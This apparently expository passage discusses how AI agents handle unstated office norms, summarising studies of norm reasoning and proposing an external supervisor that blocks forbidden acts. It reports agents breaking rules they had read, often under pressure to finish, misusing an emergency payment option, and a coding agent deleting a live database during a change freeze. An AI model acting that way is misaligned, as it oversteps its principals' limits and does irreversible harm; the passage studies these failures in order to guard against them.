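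Writing background norms means spelling out these implied terms in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that research aim instead to build AI that can replicate how people connect an incomplete contract to the structure around it. An agent that could predict what a court or a colleague would say about burning records wouldn't need a norm against it.

Courts decide after they know what happened, while an agent has to decide beforehand. Courts can also order compensation, but money is a poor remedy for a lost thesis, and an agent with no money can't pay it. An office therefore needs somebody, such as the file's owner or the legal department, who can fill a gap in the norms before the agent acts. The comparison with courts is reassuring about incomplete norm bases in general, but it makes irreversible acts look more worrying, because the usual remedy comes too late for them.

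### Relying on a language model's judgement

A language model is the obvious choice for predicting what a colleague would say, because it has learned from a vast amount of text about how people behave. Test results from early 2026 differ widely on how well this works.

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu published the most encouraging results in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026). They gave five models 30 short stories about five familiar norms, such as not littering and knocking before entering a room, and asked eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether somebody had violated it. The models averaged 95.3% on written stories and 83.6% on comic strips of the same stories. Their median score fell to 75% on stories in which somebody punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violator.

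But recognising littering in a story about littering is easier than remembering a norm in the middle of another task. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) left the norm unstated. In a typical scene, somebody who is cooking asks for a mug when one is clean and two are dirty, and the model has to work out which mug they mean. Twelve models were right about 44% of the time on average. When the prompt listed the norms, the average rose to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1 went from 57.0% to 99.6%.

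There is good evidence that models follow the norms once given them, at least for GPT-4.1 and a list of nine norms and priorities. It is doubtful that models lack the norms to begin with, because most of the models tested were small and people didn't agree on the answers either. Abrams and colleagues built their 9,000 scenes from 51 that they had tested on people. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of people's responses picked the expected object and nothing else. Some of the answers counted as model errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous request, and the list of norms specified which reading the researchers had in mind.

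Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, came closest to the shared-disk example. One of their requests is "Delete old documents to free up space", which they take to exclude active projects and files without backups. They tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone scenarios with unstated requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. No model passed more than half of the scenarios that risked irreversible harm.

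These pass rates don't show how often an agent would fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, and the agents couldn't ask questions. Their analysis of partial failures is more useful. Agents often acted on what they could see at the start and didn't look for facts that would have changed their decision, such as a calendar conflict. In those cases, a longer list of norms wouldn't have helped much unless it also included where to look.

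Agents also make poor use of the chance to ask. Ji and colleagues gave five combinations of model and software 69 maintenance tasks, each with 32 versions of the instruction. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the exact target to 8.6% when it described the target most vaguely. The agents generally guessed which object the user meant.

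Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A careful person would hesitate more before deleting a live database than before deleting a test file. Ji and colleagues signaled the danger only through the wording of the instruction, so the agents may have missed a cue that would be more obvious in a real system. The result is still a good reason not to let an agent judge for itself whether the stakes are high enough that it should ask first.

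### When the agent has read the rule

All this assumes that an agent which knows a norm will follow it. Lee and colleagues tested that assumption in 97 office scenarios where the agent could complete the task only by breaking a rule. In one version the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. In another, the user stated the same rule in the instruction. They also compared ordinary runs with runs in which the software told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work when it stopped. Across 12 open-weight models, agents broke the rule this often:

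| Where the rule appeared | Ordinary run | Agent pressed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Agents that broke a rule had rarely missed it. In 98.3% of the cases where they broke a rule from a document under pressure, the rule had appeared on their screen before they used any work tool. In a sample of these violations, 89% of the agents had written the rule down in their reasoning before breaking it. They most often gave the user's goal as their reason.

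These are background norms in almost exactly the sense of the office example, because someone other than the person assigning the task set them. The results suggest that an agent can ignore even an excellent office handbook. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke rules from documents in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, so language models don't inevitably ignore the handbook.

The same failure has occurred in practice with a directly stated rule. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how agents fail the people who use them, recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes, after the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Improving the list of norms would not have prevented this, because the list already included the relevant norm.

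In Lee and colleagues' sample, agents most often broke the rules by using an emergency option after the normal route was blocked, even though the conditions for using it weren't met. One agent noted that the documents reserved an option for payments the bank had returned, then used it for another payment. The agent acted as though the exception applied, whereas in norm avoidance an agent makes the exception apply. A normative supervisor with correct facts would have discarded the exception and blocked the payment.

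### Combining rules with a model's judgement

A norm base and a language model have largely opposite weaknesses. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe rule-based systems as easy to audit and edit but brittle when a question falls outside their rules. A language model can respond to almost any situation, but telling it something doesn't reliably change its beliefs. A fact in a prompt lasts only for that session, and retraining is expensive.

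An office could divide the work like this:

1. It puts the most important background norms in every instruction, where agents seem to take them more seriously than in a handbook.
2. A supervisor outside the model checks each act against the norm base and blocks anything that the theory proves forbidden.
3. If no norm covers an act, the model judges whether anybody might object. If so, the agent asks a person.

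In this design, the model can make the agent more cautious but can't lift a prohibition. This restriction matters because people have managed to manipulate language models, as Olson and colleagues point out. If someone persuades the model to approve deleting a held file, the supervisor still has to allow the deletion. The rule about when to ask should also be in the norm base, because the agents in Ji and colleagues' test responded so little to the possible damage.

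In a smaller study, *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but reduced the share of tasks they completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. That trade-off would be worthwhile for irreversible deletions but not for renaming folders, so an office should probably require confirmation only where it can't undo the result.

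The combination doesn't remove the problem of shared assumptions. People seldom write down what they take for granted, such as not using a stranger's toothbrush, an example from Abrams and colleagues. Models learn mostly from what people write, so a norm that neither reviewer thought to list may be one that the model rarely saw in its training data. If the model detected 70% of missing norms of every kind, it would reduce the ten unlisted norms in the reviewers' example to three, but more may remain if it is worse at detecting the ones people leave unwritten.

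An office can measure part of this by hiding norms it already has. For example, it could remove n3 from the norm base on a copy of the disk and see whether the model flags the deletion when the agent tries to delete a file under legal hold. Repeating this for each norm would show how often the model can fill a known gap. The result would probably overestimate how often it can fill unknown gaps, since somebody has already thought of every norm in the test.
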